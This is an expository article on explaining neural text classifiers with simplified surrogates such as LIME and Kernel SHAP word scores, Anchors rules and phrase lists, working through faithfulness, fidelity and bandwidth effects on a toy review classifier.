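# Rules and Heatmaps as Simplified Explanations of Neural Text Models, and How Faithful They Are

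## Explaining a text model with something simpler

A neural text classifier takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as positive and negative for a restaurant review, or spam and not spam for an email. These models are often very accurate, but even the people who train them usually cannot tell why a particular text got a particular label. A common remedy is to explain the model with something much simpler that gives roughly the same answers and that a person can understand at a glance, such as a score for each word, a short if-then rule, or a list of telling phrases. Readers usually see these explanations as coloured words in the original text.

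An explanation that is simpler than the model it explains has to leave something out. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats explanations as inherently approximate, simplified and possibly imprecise. How much an explanation leaves out depends on both the model and the simplification, so it helps to describe the model first.

### From words to a probability

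Text classifiers used to be simple enough to read. A logistic regression, for instance, has one weight for each word in its vocabulary, such as +2 for "good" and −3 for "terrible". It adds up the weights of the words in the text and converts the total into a probability, so anyone can see the reason for an answer by looking at the sum. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes the change that ended this, the field's move from linear models over sparse inputs (a long row of numbers, one per vocabulary word, nearly all zero) to non-linear networks over dense ones.

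In a dense input each word is a vector, a list of numbers that training has adjusted, and no single number in the list has an agreed meaning. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used 300 numbers per word for a classifier of Yelp reviews. Their network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design that processes a text one word at a time. At each word it updates a running vector, the hidden state, using the new word's vector and the previous state. After the last word, the hidden state $h_T$ stands for the whole text. The model also holds a row of weights $W_i$ for each class $i$. Multiplying that row by the hidden state gives the class a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

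$$p_i = \frac{e^{W_i h_T}}{\sum_j e^{W_j h_T}}$$

If "positive" scores 2 and "negative" scores 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, combine the words differently, but the last step is much the same. They multiply a hidden state by a set of output weights to get a score for each possible output.

Anyone who has the model can print out every weight, but the effect of a weight depends on the input. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, followed by two layers of three neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. For the input (0, 1), the sums in the first layer are 1, −2 and 1, so its neurons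 output 1, 0 and 1.

The middle neuron's connections to the next layer have the weights −7, 6 and 4. These weights look important, but they have no effect for any permitted input, because the neuron's sum is always −2 times the second input and so can never be positive. The biggest weight in either layer, a 9, leads out of the third neuron. It has an effect for the input (0, 1) but not for (1, 0). A person who read the weights without running the inputs would misjudge both neurons, and this network has fewer than twenty weights in the two layers, compared with billions in a language model.

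Standard training does not make a model easier to explain, and may make it harder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to training that rewards only accurate prediction. Nothing pushes the numbers inside the network to line up with ideas that people have names for, so they tend not to. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers give as sparse a description of its computation as sparse autoencoders do, which are separate networks trained to split a model's internal vectors into more readable parts. Some of the network is therefore readable, but a readable neuron falls far short of explaining why the model classified a particular review as positive.

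### A classifier with its logic in plain sight

An explanation of a model is hard to judge when nobody understands the model. One solution is to test explanation methods on a model simple enough to understand fully. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) does this with a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad", and negative otherwise.

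Suppose a long review contains "good", "not" and "bad" once each, among many other words. The classifier returns positive for two separate reasons. The table shows its output with some of the three words deleted.

| Which of the three words remain | Output |
|---|---|
| "good", with or without the others | positive |
| "not" and "bad", without "good" | positive |
| only "not", only "bad", or none of them | negative |

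Deleting any one word from the review doesn't change the output. Turning the output negative requires deleting "good" and at least one of the other two words.

This classifier is poor at judging restaurants because it ignores word order, so it counts "not good at all" as praise. An explanation should still describe what the classifier does, however silly, and anyone can check whether it does because the classifier's logic is known. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, used small decision trees of the same kind to check LIME, a widely used method for scoring words. If a method explains such a classifier badly, there is little reason to trust it on a real network, though explaining it well is only an easy test.

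### Scores, rules and phrase lists

A word score, also called an attribution, measures how much a word pushes the model towards or away from an output. For the review classifier, one could set the scores by hand, giving 2 points to "good" and 1 each to "not" and "bad", and count a review as positive if it has at least 2 points. This reproduces the classifier perfectly. But someone who sees the three scores without the threshold will probably conclude that "not" alone makes a review a little more positive, when it has no effect on its own.

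Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, that scores of this kind depend on replacing the network's representation of the text with one a reader can understand. The network computes with word vectors, which mean nothing to a reader. The explanation uses a list of ones and zeros recording which words are present, so it can only describe the network's behavior in terms of which words are there.

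A rule is an if-then statement that predicts an output when certain words or patterns are present. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example sentence "This movie is not bad", with the rule that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the prediction is positive. A rule makes clear when it applies, so the reader knows not to rely on this one if either word is missing. For the long review, the rule "if the text contains 'good', predict positive" is correct but leaves out half of the classifier's logic.

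A phrase list is a set of small rules ordered by strength. In Murdoch and Szlam's version, a program looks for the top phrase in the text, then the next, and returns the class that belongs to the first phrase it finds. Phrases high on their Yelp lists included "definitely come back again" for positive and "worst customer service ever" for negative. A list for the review classifier might contain "good" and "not bad", and it would then miss every review in which "not" and "bad" are separated and "good" does not appear.

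All of these can be shown as a heatmap, in which the words of the input text are coloured according to their scores or their membership in a rule. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers from the main conferences of the preceding seven years and found that 33 displayed their explanations with some form of colouring or highlighting. The survey separates the mathematical task of deriving an explanation from the design task of presenting it. This distinction is useful because the word "good" highlighted in green looks the same whether the colour comes from a score or a rule.

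### One prediction or the whole model

Explanations can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour on any input. In Danilevsky and colleagues' survey, 46 of the 50 papers offered local explanations.

A statement can easily be true as a local explanation but false as a global one. For a review that contains "good" and neither of the other words, "it contains 'good'" is a complete local explanation, but it is false as an explanation of the whole classifier. Explaining a real network globally is much harder. In their 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues object to using a simple model for this because it cannot capture all of the complex one, and the user cannot tell where it fails. Local explanations are more accurate, but they hold only for texts close to the one being explained, and it is often unclear how close a text must be.

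Most explanation methods are post hoc, meaning that they explain a finished model without changing it. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 methods for language models in a table, and 20 of them are post hoc. The alternative is to build a model whose workings are readable from the outset. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, a language model in which predictions pass through a layer of named concepts, so that each output's score splits exactly into contributions from those concepts plus a remainder. Its average benchmark performance came within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, although many people had expected this approach to severely weaken the model.

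Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), however, warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* against accepting untested claims that a model is "interpretable by design". Their example is attention, which a network uses to weigh some words more heavily than others as it processes a text. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on them. Madsen and colleagues make a fairly modest claim. Their guarantee covers particular questions about an output, and they do not say that a person could understand every neuron.

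### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly criticize researchers for confusing two qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

In this classifier, adding "bad" to a text either leaves the output unchanged or turns it positive. A heatmap of the long review that showed "good" in green and "bad" in red would therefore be wrong about "bad". Almost anyone would still find it plausible, because "bad" is a negative word in English, but the classifier doesn't use the meanings of words.

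Trusting an unfaithful explanation does little harm when the model is reading restaurant reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because a strange one would at least put the judge on guard. The 2018 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues contains a rule from a model of this sort, and its conditions for predicting a new arrest include being male and being black. A judge who saw a convincing explanation that mentioned only prior offences would not learn about those conditions.

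An explanation can also improve people's work without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the heatmaps would describe how the model worked. Sun lists this practical benefit separately, as utility.

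Fidelity, the easiest of these qualities to measure, is how often, or how closely, the simple model's outputs match those of the model it explains. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, defined it as the percentage of test cases on which a decision tree and the network it explained gave the same answer. On heart-disease records, their tree agreed with the network 94.1% of the time. The network was right in 84.5% of cases and the tree in 81.8%. Fidelity is different from accuracy, because a tree that matched the network perfectly would also copy its errors.

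A rule with high fidelity can still miss much of a model's logic. If only 2% of the test reviews contain "not" and "bad" without "good", the rule "positive if 'good' is present, otherwise negative" has a fidelity of 98% but misses half of the logic. Even perfect agreement does not prove that two processes are the same. A program that returns positive if the text contains "good" or "not", and also contains "good" or "bad", gives the same output as the review classifier on every possible text, using different tests. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the next output, but it does to someone who wants to know how the classifier works inside. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the work on testing explanations treats equal predictions as a sign of equal reasoning.

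Papers often write "fidelity" where they mean faithfulness. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used "local fidelity" and "locally faithful" for the same thing. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, since an approximation loses information and must therefore be wrong on some inputs. They would rather judge faithfulness by degree, asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of text.

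### A short history

The idea predates current language models. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik cited attempts to extract rules from neural networks going back to 1988, and their own algorithm, TREPAN, grew a decision tree by querying a trained network as a black box. Their data were congressional votes, medical records and DNA sequences. LIME brought local word scores to text classifiers in 2016. A year later, Murdoch and Szlam extracted ranked phrases from inside LSTMs, and in 2018 the team behind LIME, partly dissatisfied with scores, proposed short rules called anchors. In 2025, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues applied rules to transformers in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They looked for rules that describe single components inside GPT-2 small, an early language model. In a rule of this kind, a Canadian city earlier in the text, followed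 later by "speaks", makes "English" more likely as the next word.

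## Fitting word scores around one text

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) scores the words in a text by making thousands of copies with random words deleted and recording the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple sum to the results, with one coefficient per word, and uses each coefficient as that word's score. LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier that takes text and returns a number. *Green LIME* (2025) counted more than 1,000 articles in the Scopus database that had the method's full name in their title, abstract or keywords by December 2024.

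Even rough scores can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would not help it elsewhere. To reveal this problem, LIME only had to pick out the right words. Reading the scores as quantities requires them to be more accurate, and whether they are accurate enough depends on how LIME computes them.

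### From deleted words to scores

The review "great food and great service at good prices" has seven distinct words because "great" appears twice. To alter it, LIME first draws the number of distinct words to delete, with every number from one to seven equally likely. It then picks that many at random and deletes every occurrence of each. If it draws two and picks "great" and "at", the altered text is "food and service good prices".

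LIME records this text as a list of ones and zeros, $z = (0,1,1,1,0,1,1)$, showing which of the seven words remain. It then runs the model on the text to get the probability $y$ of the label it is explaining. By default it does this for 5,000 altered texts, which form the neighbourhood on which it fits the scores.

Some of these texts have lost one word and others have lost nearly everything, so LIME gives more weight to those closer to the original. It measures closeness by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. The original text is a list of ones, so an altered text that has lost $s$ of its $d$ distinct words lies at a distance of $1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$. The kernel, a function that turns distance into weight, is

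$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Its default is 0.25, which appears as 25 in LIME's code because the code multiplies distances by 100. The altered review above has a distance of 0.15 and a weight of 0.83. Removing six of the seven words would give a weight of 0.05. The weight depends only on how many words are missing, so removing "great" lowers it as much as removing "at".

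The last step is a weighted ridge regression. LIME looks for the intercept $\beta_0$ and the word scores $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

The first part adds up the squared differences between the model's outputs and the sum's outputs, giving more weight to texts close to the original. The second part penalises large coefficients. This penalty has little effect at the default $\lambda = 1$, as *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* points out, because the first part grows with the number of altered texts (5,000), while the second grows only with the number of distinct words (a few dozen in a typical review).

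Users rarely see a score for every word. Ribeiro and colleagues first choose a fixed number of words with Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit the scores for those words alone. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around LIME, limits the explanation to ten words by default.

The altered texts contain only words from the original, so the scores can't show how adding a word such as "terrible" would affect the model's output. All occurrences of a word share one score, even if the model treats them differently. Many altered texts are also ungrammatical fragments, which is one reason some newer methods have a language model write them instead.

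A weighted sum is also a crude approximation of a model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggested measuring how well the sum matches the model's outputs on the altered texts and showing the user the result.

### What the scores converge to

Because the deletions are random, two runs of LIME on the same review give slightly different scores. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that as the number of altered texts grows, the scores approach fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and LIME's settings. This lets them analyse those values separately from the sampling noise.

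As stated, the theorem guarantees very little at LIME's default settings. The number of altered texts it requires grows with $d^9 e^{10/\nu^2}$, which exceeds $10^{80}$ for a review of 35 distinct words at the default bandwidth, while LIME uses 5,000. Much of the gap probably comes from the method of proof. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the true dependence on $d$ is milder, and in their experiments with 5,000 texts, the scores from repeated runs clustered around the predicted values.

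They also showed that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its word scores are the sums of theirs, apart from sampling noise. This makes complicated models easier to analyse, since one can explain the parts separately. The result applies to whatever number LIME receives from the model, which for a neural classifier could be a probability or the class score that goes into the softmax. Because softmax is not linear, word scores for one do not convert simply into word scores for the other.

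A linear model offers a direct check, because its coefficients are already an explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau took linear models whose inputs are TF-IDF values (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which are high for words that are frequent in a text but rare in the wider collection. If word $j$ occurs $m_j$ times in the text, and $N_j$ of the collection's $N$ documents contain it, its value is

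$$\phi_j=\frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 v_k^2}},\qquad v_j=\log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1$$

If the linear model multiplies $\phi_j$ by a coefficient $a_j$, the word contributes $a_j\phi_j$ to the output, but LIME's score for it is about $1.36\,a_j\phi_j$. The factor of 1.36 arises because deleting words shrinks the denominator of the TF-IDF values, which raises the values of the remaining words. In altered texts that keep a given word, its value is about 22% higher on average than in the original.

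The factor is roughly the same for every word, so it preserves the ranking of the words and the ratios between their scores. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel and a text in which no single word dominates, but its predictions closely matched 100 runs at the default bandwidth on a text of 29 distinct words.

### Scores for the review classifier

The same theory gives exact scores for the classifier that returns positive for "good", or for "not" and "bad" together. Let each word stand for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The classifier's output is then

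$$f = \text{good} + \text{not}\cdot\text{bad} - \text{good}\cdot\text{not}\cdot\text{bad}$$

The last term stops a review that meets both conditions from counting twice. Since explanations add, we can find the scores for each of the three products and combine them.

Suppose the review is long and the kernel so wide that every altered text has the same weight. The share of words that an altered text keeps is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the chance that $p$ particular words all survive is $1/(p+1)$. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas reduce to a simple rule in this limit. A product of $p$ word indicators gives each of its own words a score of

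$$6\left(\frac{1}{p+1}-\frac{1}{p+2}\right)$$

and every other word a score of zero. The intercept is $4/(p+1)-6/(p+2)$.

| Product | Score for each of its words | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 |
| not · bad | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| good · not · bad | 0.3 | −0.20 |

The first product adds 1 to the score for "good" and the third subtracts 0.3, which leaves 0.7. The scores for "not" and "bad" are each 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The intercept is 0 − 0.17 + 0.20, or about 0.03. We can use these numbers to compare LIME's sum with the classifier's output on any altered review.

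| Which of the three words remain | Classifier | LIME's sum |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 1 | 1.13 |
| "good" and one other | 1 | 0.93 |
| only "good" | 1 | 0.73 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 | 0.43 |
| only "not" or only "bad" | 0 | 0.23 |
| none | 0 | 0.03 |

LIME picks out the right three words and correctly ranks "good" first. But someone who takes its score of 0.7 literally will expect the classifier's output to drop sharply when "good" is removed. The sum falls to 0.43, but the classifier still returns 1. On the full review, the sum is 1.13, which is too high to be a probability.

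More samples would not help, because no weighted sum can match this classifier. Deleting "good" from the full review changes nothing, so its score would have to be 0. Adding "good" to a review with none of the three words moves the output from 0 to 1, so its score would have to be 1. The fit settles for an average of the word's effect over all the altered texts. If $t$ is the share of words that a text keeps, the average gives weight $6t(1-t)$ to each value of $t$, so texts with about half their words count most. Adding "good" has no effect when "not" and "bad" have both survived, which happens with probability $t^2$, and its average effect is

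$$\int_0^1 6t(1-t)(1-t^2)\,dt = 0.7$$

The sum still puts the cases in the right order, so it reproduces the classifier perfectly with any cut-off between 0.23 and 0.43, as the hand-set scores of 2, 1 and 1 do with a suitable cut-off. With the more natural cut-off of 0.5, it would disagree with the classifier on every review that has "not" and "bad" but no "good".

Mardaoui and Garreau tested a classifier with this structure, which returned 1 if a text contained "food", or both "about" and "everything". They ran LIME 100 times at its default settings on a Yelp review of 35 distinct words. As the theory predicted, "food" had the highest score, the other two words had lower positive scores, and the remaining words were near zero. The result supports using LIME to find the words that matter, but it is much weaker evidence that the scores describe how the classifier combines those words.

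### How the bandwidth changes the scores

The score of 0.7 assumes a very wide kernel. With other bandwidths, the same formulas give different scores for the same classifier and the same long review.

| Bandwidth | "good" | "not" and "bad", each |
|---|---|---|
| very wide | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| close to zero | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are correct for a very narrow kernel. Such a kernel counts only texts that have lost a tiny share of their words, and deleting any single word from this review leaves the output unchanged. Each row is an accurate average over a different neighbourhood. "Good" is 3.5 times as important as "not" in the first row and less than 2.5 times as important in the third, and nothing about the classifier determines which ratio is right.

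A word's score can also change sign when the bandwidth changes. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the score of the word "came" in one explanation and found it negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. This can happen when a word raises the output in nearly complete texts but lowers it in heavily cut ones, or the reverse. The review classifier's scores cannot change sign this way, because adding one of its three words never lowers the output. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, warns that a neighbourhood of a different size can produce opposite explanations.

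Tabular data has the same problem. *Regional Explanations* (2026) applied LIME to a table of 1,000 German credit applicants with 20 features each, and found that slight changes in bandwidth could change the coefficients a lot. It also explains that the bandwidth is hard to tune because, on real data, nobody knows the true local importance of a feature to check the coefficients against.

Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and found the default unsatisfactory in many respects. Several later variants of LIME set it automatically. One of them, OptiLIME, searches for the bandwidth that best balances stability between runs against fidelity to the model, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025).

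These two goals conflict because a narrow kernel follows the model more closely near the original text but gives most of the samples very little weight. At a bandwidth of 0.1, a text that has lost half its words gets a weight of about 0.01, so a small part of the 5,000 texts determines the scores, which become noisier. Balancing the two goals is sensible engineering, but it doesn't determine how large a neighbourhood the reader's question concerns. *Green LIME* describes the choice of width as still under discussion among researchers.

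Libraries also differ in settings other than the bandwidth. DIANNA keeps LIME's 5,000 altered texts and its bandwidth of 25. Interpreto, another library, makes only 100 altered texts by default, sets the probability of altering a word to 0.5, and uses class scores instead of probabilities. If each word of a long review is removed independently with probability 0.5, nearly every altered text keeps about half of the review's words. The review classifier's scores, averaged over many runs, would then be 0.75 for "good" and 0.25 for each of the others. A single run with only 100 texts could give noticeably different scores. Two people could therefore report different "LIME scores" for the same prediction because they used different software.

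### Kernel SHAP and Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the kernel from properties the scores should have, instead of tuning it. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For a text, the method starts with no words, adds them one at a time in random order, and credits each word with the resulting change in the model's output. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

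The three words in the review classifier can be added in six orders, and a word's Shapley value is the share of those orders in which adding it turns the output positive. "Good" does this in four orders, all except the two in which "not" and "bad" both come before it. In those two, whichever of "not" and "bad" comes second turns the output positive. The Shapley values are therefore 4/6 (about 0.67) for "good" and 1/6 (about 0.17) each for "not" and "bad".

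Going through every order is hopeless for a real text. Lundberg and Lee's method, Kernel SHAP, gets the same numbers from LIME's regression by dropping the penalty and changing the kernel. A text that keeps $k$ of its $d$ distinct words gets the weight

$$\pi = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

This weight is infinite for the full text and the empty one, which forces the sum to match the model exactly on both. Among the other texts, those that keep almost all or almost none of their words get the most weight, whereas LIME's kernel gives almost no weight to texts with few words left. For a long review, the scores are again average effects, but they weight every value of $t$ equally instead of by $6t(1-t)$. This is why 0.67 is so close to LIME's 0.7.

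Kernel SHAP guarantees three properties. Local accuracy means that the intercept and the scores add up to the model's output for the original text. Here, 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17 add up to the output of 1 before rounding, while LIME's values add up to 1.13. Missingness means that features absent from the input get no score. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations that sum scores over the words present, only Shapley values have all three properties. With its hand-picked kernel, LIME lacks local accuracy, consistency or both.

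The proof assumes a regression over all $2^d$ possible altered texts, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. In practice, Kernel SHAP uses a sample of these texts, so its scores are estimates. Even exact Shapley values give little information about the model's output on most altered texts, because local accuracy makes their sum match that output only on the original text. With "good" deleted, Kernel SHAP's sum is 0.33, further from the correct answer of 1 than LIME's 0.43.

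Shapley values also depend on how a word's absence is defined. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half of the credit if both start at 0 in the baseline, but the second gets all of it if the first already starts at 1. The classifier's "not" and "bad" condition is a product of this kind, so the credit each word gets depends on whether the baseline is an empty text or a review that already contains "not".

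Sarpong and Commey sort methods of this type by the choices behind them. They place LIME in the perturbation family, where the main choice is which altered texts count as local, and Kernel SHAP in the Shapley family, where the main choice is how to represent a missing feature. The families overlap, since Kernel SHAP is LIME's regression with Shapley weights and no penalty. Their central claim is that every such method makes assumptions, and that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share those choices. By that standard, the gap between 0.7 and 0.67 for "good" is not evidence about the classifier, because the difference between the two kernels fully accounts for it.

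A more serious objection applies even when everyone agrees on the choices. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for neural networks and other moderately rich classes of model, methods that are both linear and complete can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, even close to the input. A method is linear if its explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of each, and complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. SHAP is both, while LIME is linear but not generally complete.

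The review classifier shows how this can happen. A second model that simply adds 0.67 for "good" and 0.17 each for "not" and "bad" would have the same output and Shapley values as the classifier for the long review. Deleting "good" would lower the second model's output to 0.33 but leave the classifier's at 1, and nobody could predict that difference from the Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, which can outperform more elaborate methods. Here that would take one query, with "good" deleted.

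## Searching for a short rule that is enough

No weighted sum can match the review classifier, because the effect of "good" depends on which other words are present. Anchors, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced two years after LIME, looks for a few words in the text that are enough for the prediction, rather than scoring every word. As long as those words stay, the output almost always stays the same, however the rest of the text changes. This set of words is called an anchor and works as a short if-then rule.

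One example comes from a system that answers questions about pictures. For a photo of a dog and the question "What animal is featured in this picture?", the system answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked which floor was featured. The rule shows this problem directly, while word scores might have given only a hint of it.

### Precision, coverage and length

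The precision of a rule is the share of altered texts satisfying it that receive the original prediction. For a model $f$, a text $x$ and a rule $A$, it is

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=P\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ keeps every word in }A\big)$$

where $z$ is a randomly altered copy of $x$. Anchors requires a precision of at least 0.95. The whole text always passes, since it leaves nothing to alter, but a rule that long applies to almost no other text. Anchors therefore looks for the rule with the highest coverage, the share of texts to which it applies:

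$$\max_A\ \mathrm{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge 0.95$$

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) gives the example of a positive review that calls the food great, the service not bad and the prices fine. The review's anchor was the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with precision 0.97 and coverage 0.12, meaning that 12% of the reviews in the dataset contained all four words.

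Measuring coverage this way requires a collection of real reviews, which users often don't have. The official code instead looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough:

$$\min_A\ |A|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge 0.95$$

If we measure coverage on altered copies of the text, the shortest rule also has the highest coverage. Each word survives in half of the copies, so a rule of $k$ words applies to a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them, and shorter rules always apply more often. On real reviews, the shortest rule can differ from the one with the highest coverage, because some words are more common than others. The code treats "good" and "gnocchi" as equally broad rules, although far more reviews contain "good".

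### Altering the text

To estimate a rule's precision, the official code makes copies of the text. In each copy, it keeps the rule's words and independently replaces each of the other words with the placeholder "UNK" with probability one half. For the text "Food is very good" and the rule "good", one copy might be "UNK is UNK good" and another "Food UNK very good". The estimated precision is the fraction of copies for which the model still gives the original prediction.

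LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, while Anchors keeps or removes each occurrence independently. Anchors also rarely removes only a few words from a long text. With 100 words outside the rule, nearly every copy keeps between 35 and 65 of them, so the rule's precision measures how the model behaves when about half of the text is missing.

In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words with others of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning, to keep the altered sentences coherent. The official code doesn't offer this option, but it can choose replacements with BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. Lopardo and colleagues found that using BERT took ten times as long and produced longer anchors. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) add in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* that the sentences BERT completes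 are often still meaningless.

### Searching without testing every subset

A text of 20 words has more than a million possible rules, and estimating the precision of one takes many runs of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid most of this work by building rules one word at a time. They start with an empty rule, try adding each word in the text, and keep the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision. They then try adding another word to each of those, and so on. This method, called beam search, is less likely to get stuck with a bad early choice than a search that keeps only the best candidate.

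Testing every candidate equally often would still waste effort, because a few dozen altered texts are enough to reject a rule with a precision of 0.6. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate rule is a machine, and playing it means altering the text while keeping the rule's words, running the model, and recording whether the prediction stayed the same.

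Ribeiro and colleagues choose which rules to test with KL-LUCB, a bandit algorithm by Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate rule's precision. To find the single best rule, it repeatedly tests the one with the highest average precision so far and whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops once the second rule's upper bound is no more than a set tolerance above the first rule's lower bound. A similar procedure picks the best ten.

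For a promising candidate, the search keeps sampling until the lower bound rises above 0.95, which makes the candidate an anchor, or the upper bound falls below 0.95, which rules it out. The search drops any candidate whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far, and returns the anchor with the highest coverage. Each explanation in the paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

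The bandit's tolerance in those experiments was 0.1, so the search did little to distinguish a rule with a precision of 1 from one with 0.95. This saves time, but it means an anchor doesn't always contain the best words available.

### Which words end up in the rule

Lopardo and colleagues worked out what Anchors should return for models simple enough to analyse. They assume that the search checks every possible rule, keeps the shortest ones that reach 0.95 precision, and picks the most precise of those, breaking ties at random. They also assume a two-label classifier whose input is TF-IDF values, which depend on how often each word occurs but not on word order. "UNK" is not in such a model's vocabulary, so replacing a word with it is the same as deleting the word. The theory does not cover LSTMs and transformers, which take word order into account.

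The official search is not exhaustive, so its rules were compared with those of an exhaustive search that used estimated precisions. For simple if-then classifiers, the rules were identical. For a logistic regression, a perceptron and a random forest, the Jaccard similarity (the number of words two sets share divided by the number of distinct words across both) was between 0.87 and 0.93 on short restaurant reviews, and between 0.68 and 0.75 on longer Yelp reviews. The theory therefore describes the code's behavior well on short texts and less accurately on long ones.

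The exhaustive search provably never returns a rule containing a word the model ignores. Dropping that word would leave the precision unchanged, and the search selects the shorter rule. The official code can break this guarantee. When Lopardo and colleagues gave a logistic model a coefficient of exactly zero for the word "indie", it still appeared in four anchors over 100 runs.

For linear models, the rule consists of the words with the largest positive coefficients after weighting by rarity. Suppose the model adds up $a_j v_j$ for each occurrence of word $j$, where $a_j$ is the word's coefficient and $v_j$ is its rarity, the inverse document frequency from the TF-IDF formula. It then adds an intercept $a_0$ and returns positive if the total is above zero. If the word occurs $m_j$ times in the text and the rule keeps $k_j$ of those occurrences, the total for a random altered text roughly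 follows a normal distribution, and

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)\approx\Phi\left(\frac{a_0+\frac12\sum_j a_jv_j(m_j+k_j)}{\frac12\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2v_j^2(m_j-k_j)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. Keeping one more occurrence of word $j$ raises the average total by $\frac12 a_jv_j$ and removes some of the randomness. Under a mild condition on the intercept, the best rule of any given length therefore takes the words with the largest $a_jv_j$ and leaves out words with negative coefficients.

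The guarantee for this approximation is weak for short texts. The error bound is at least $7.15/\sqrt{d}$ for a text with $d$ distinct words. With 51 or fewer distinct words, the bound is above 1, which is too large to limit the error in a probability, and the restaurant reviews averaged 11 words. In simulations, though, the approximation was close even for small $d$, as long as the rule kept less than half of the text.

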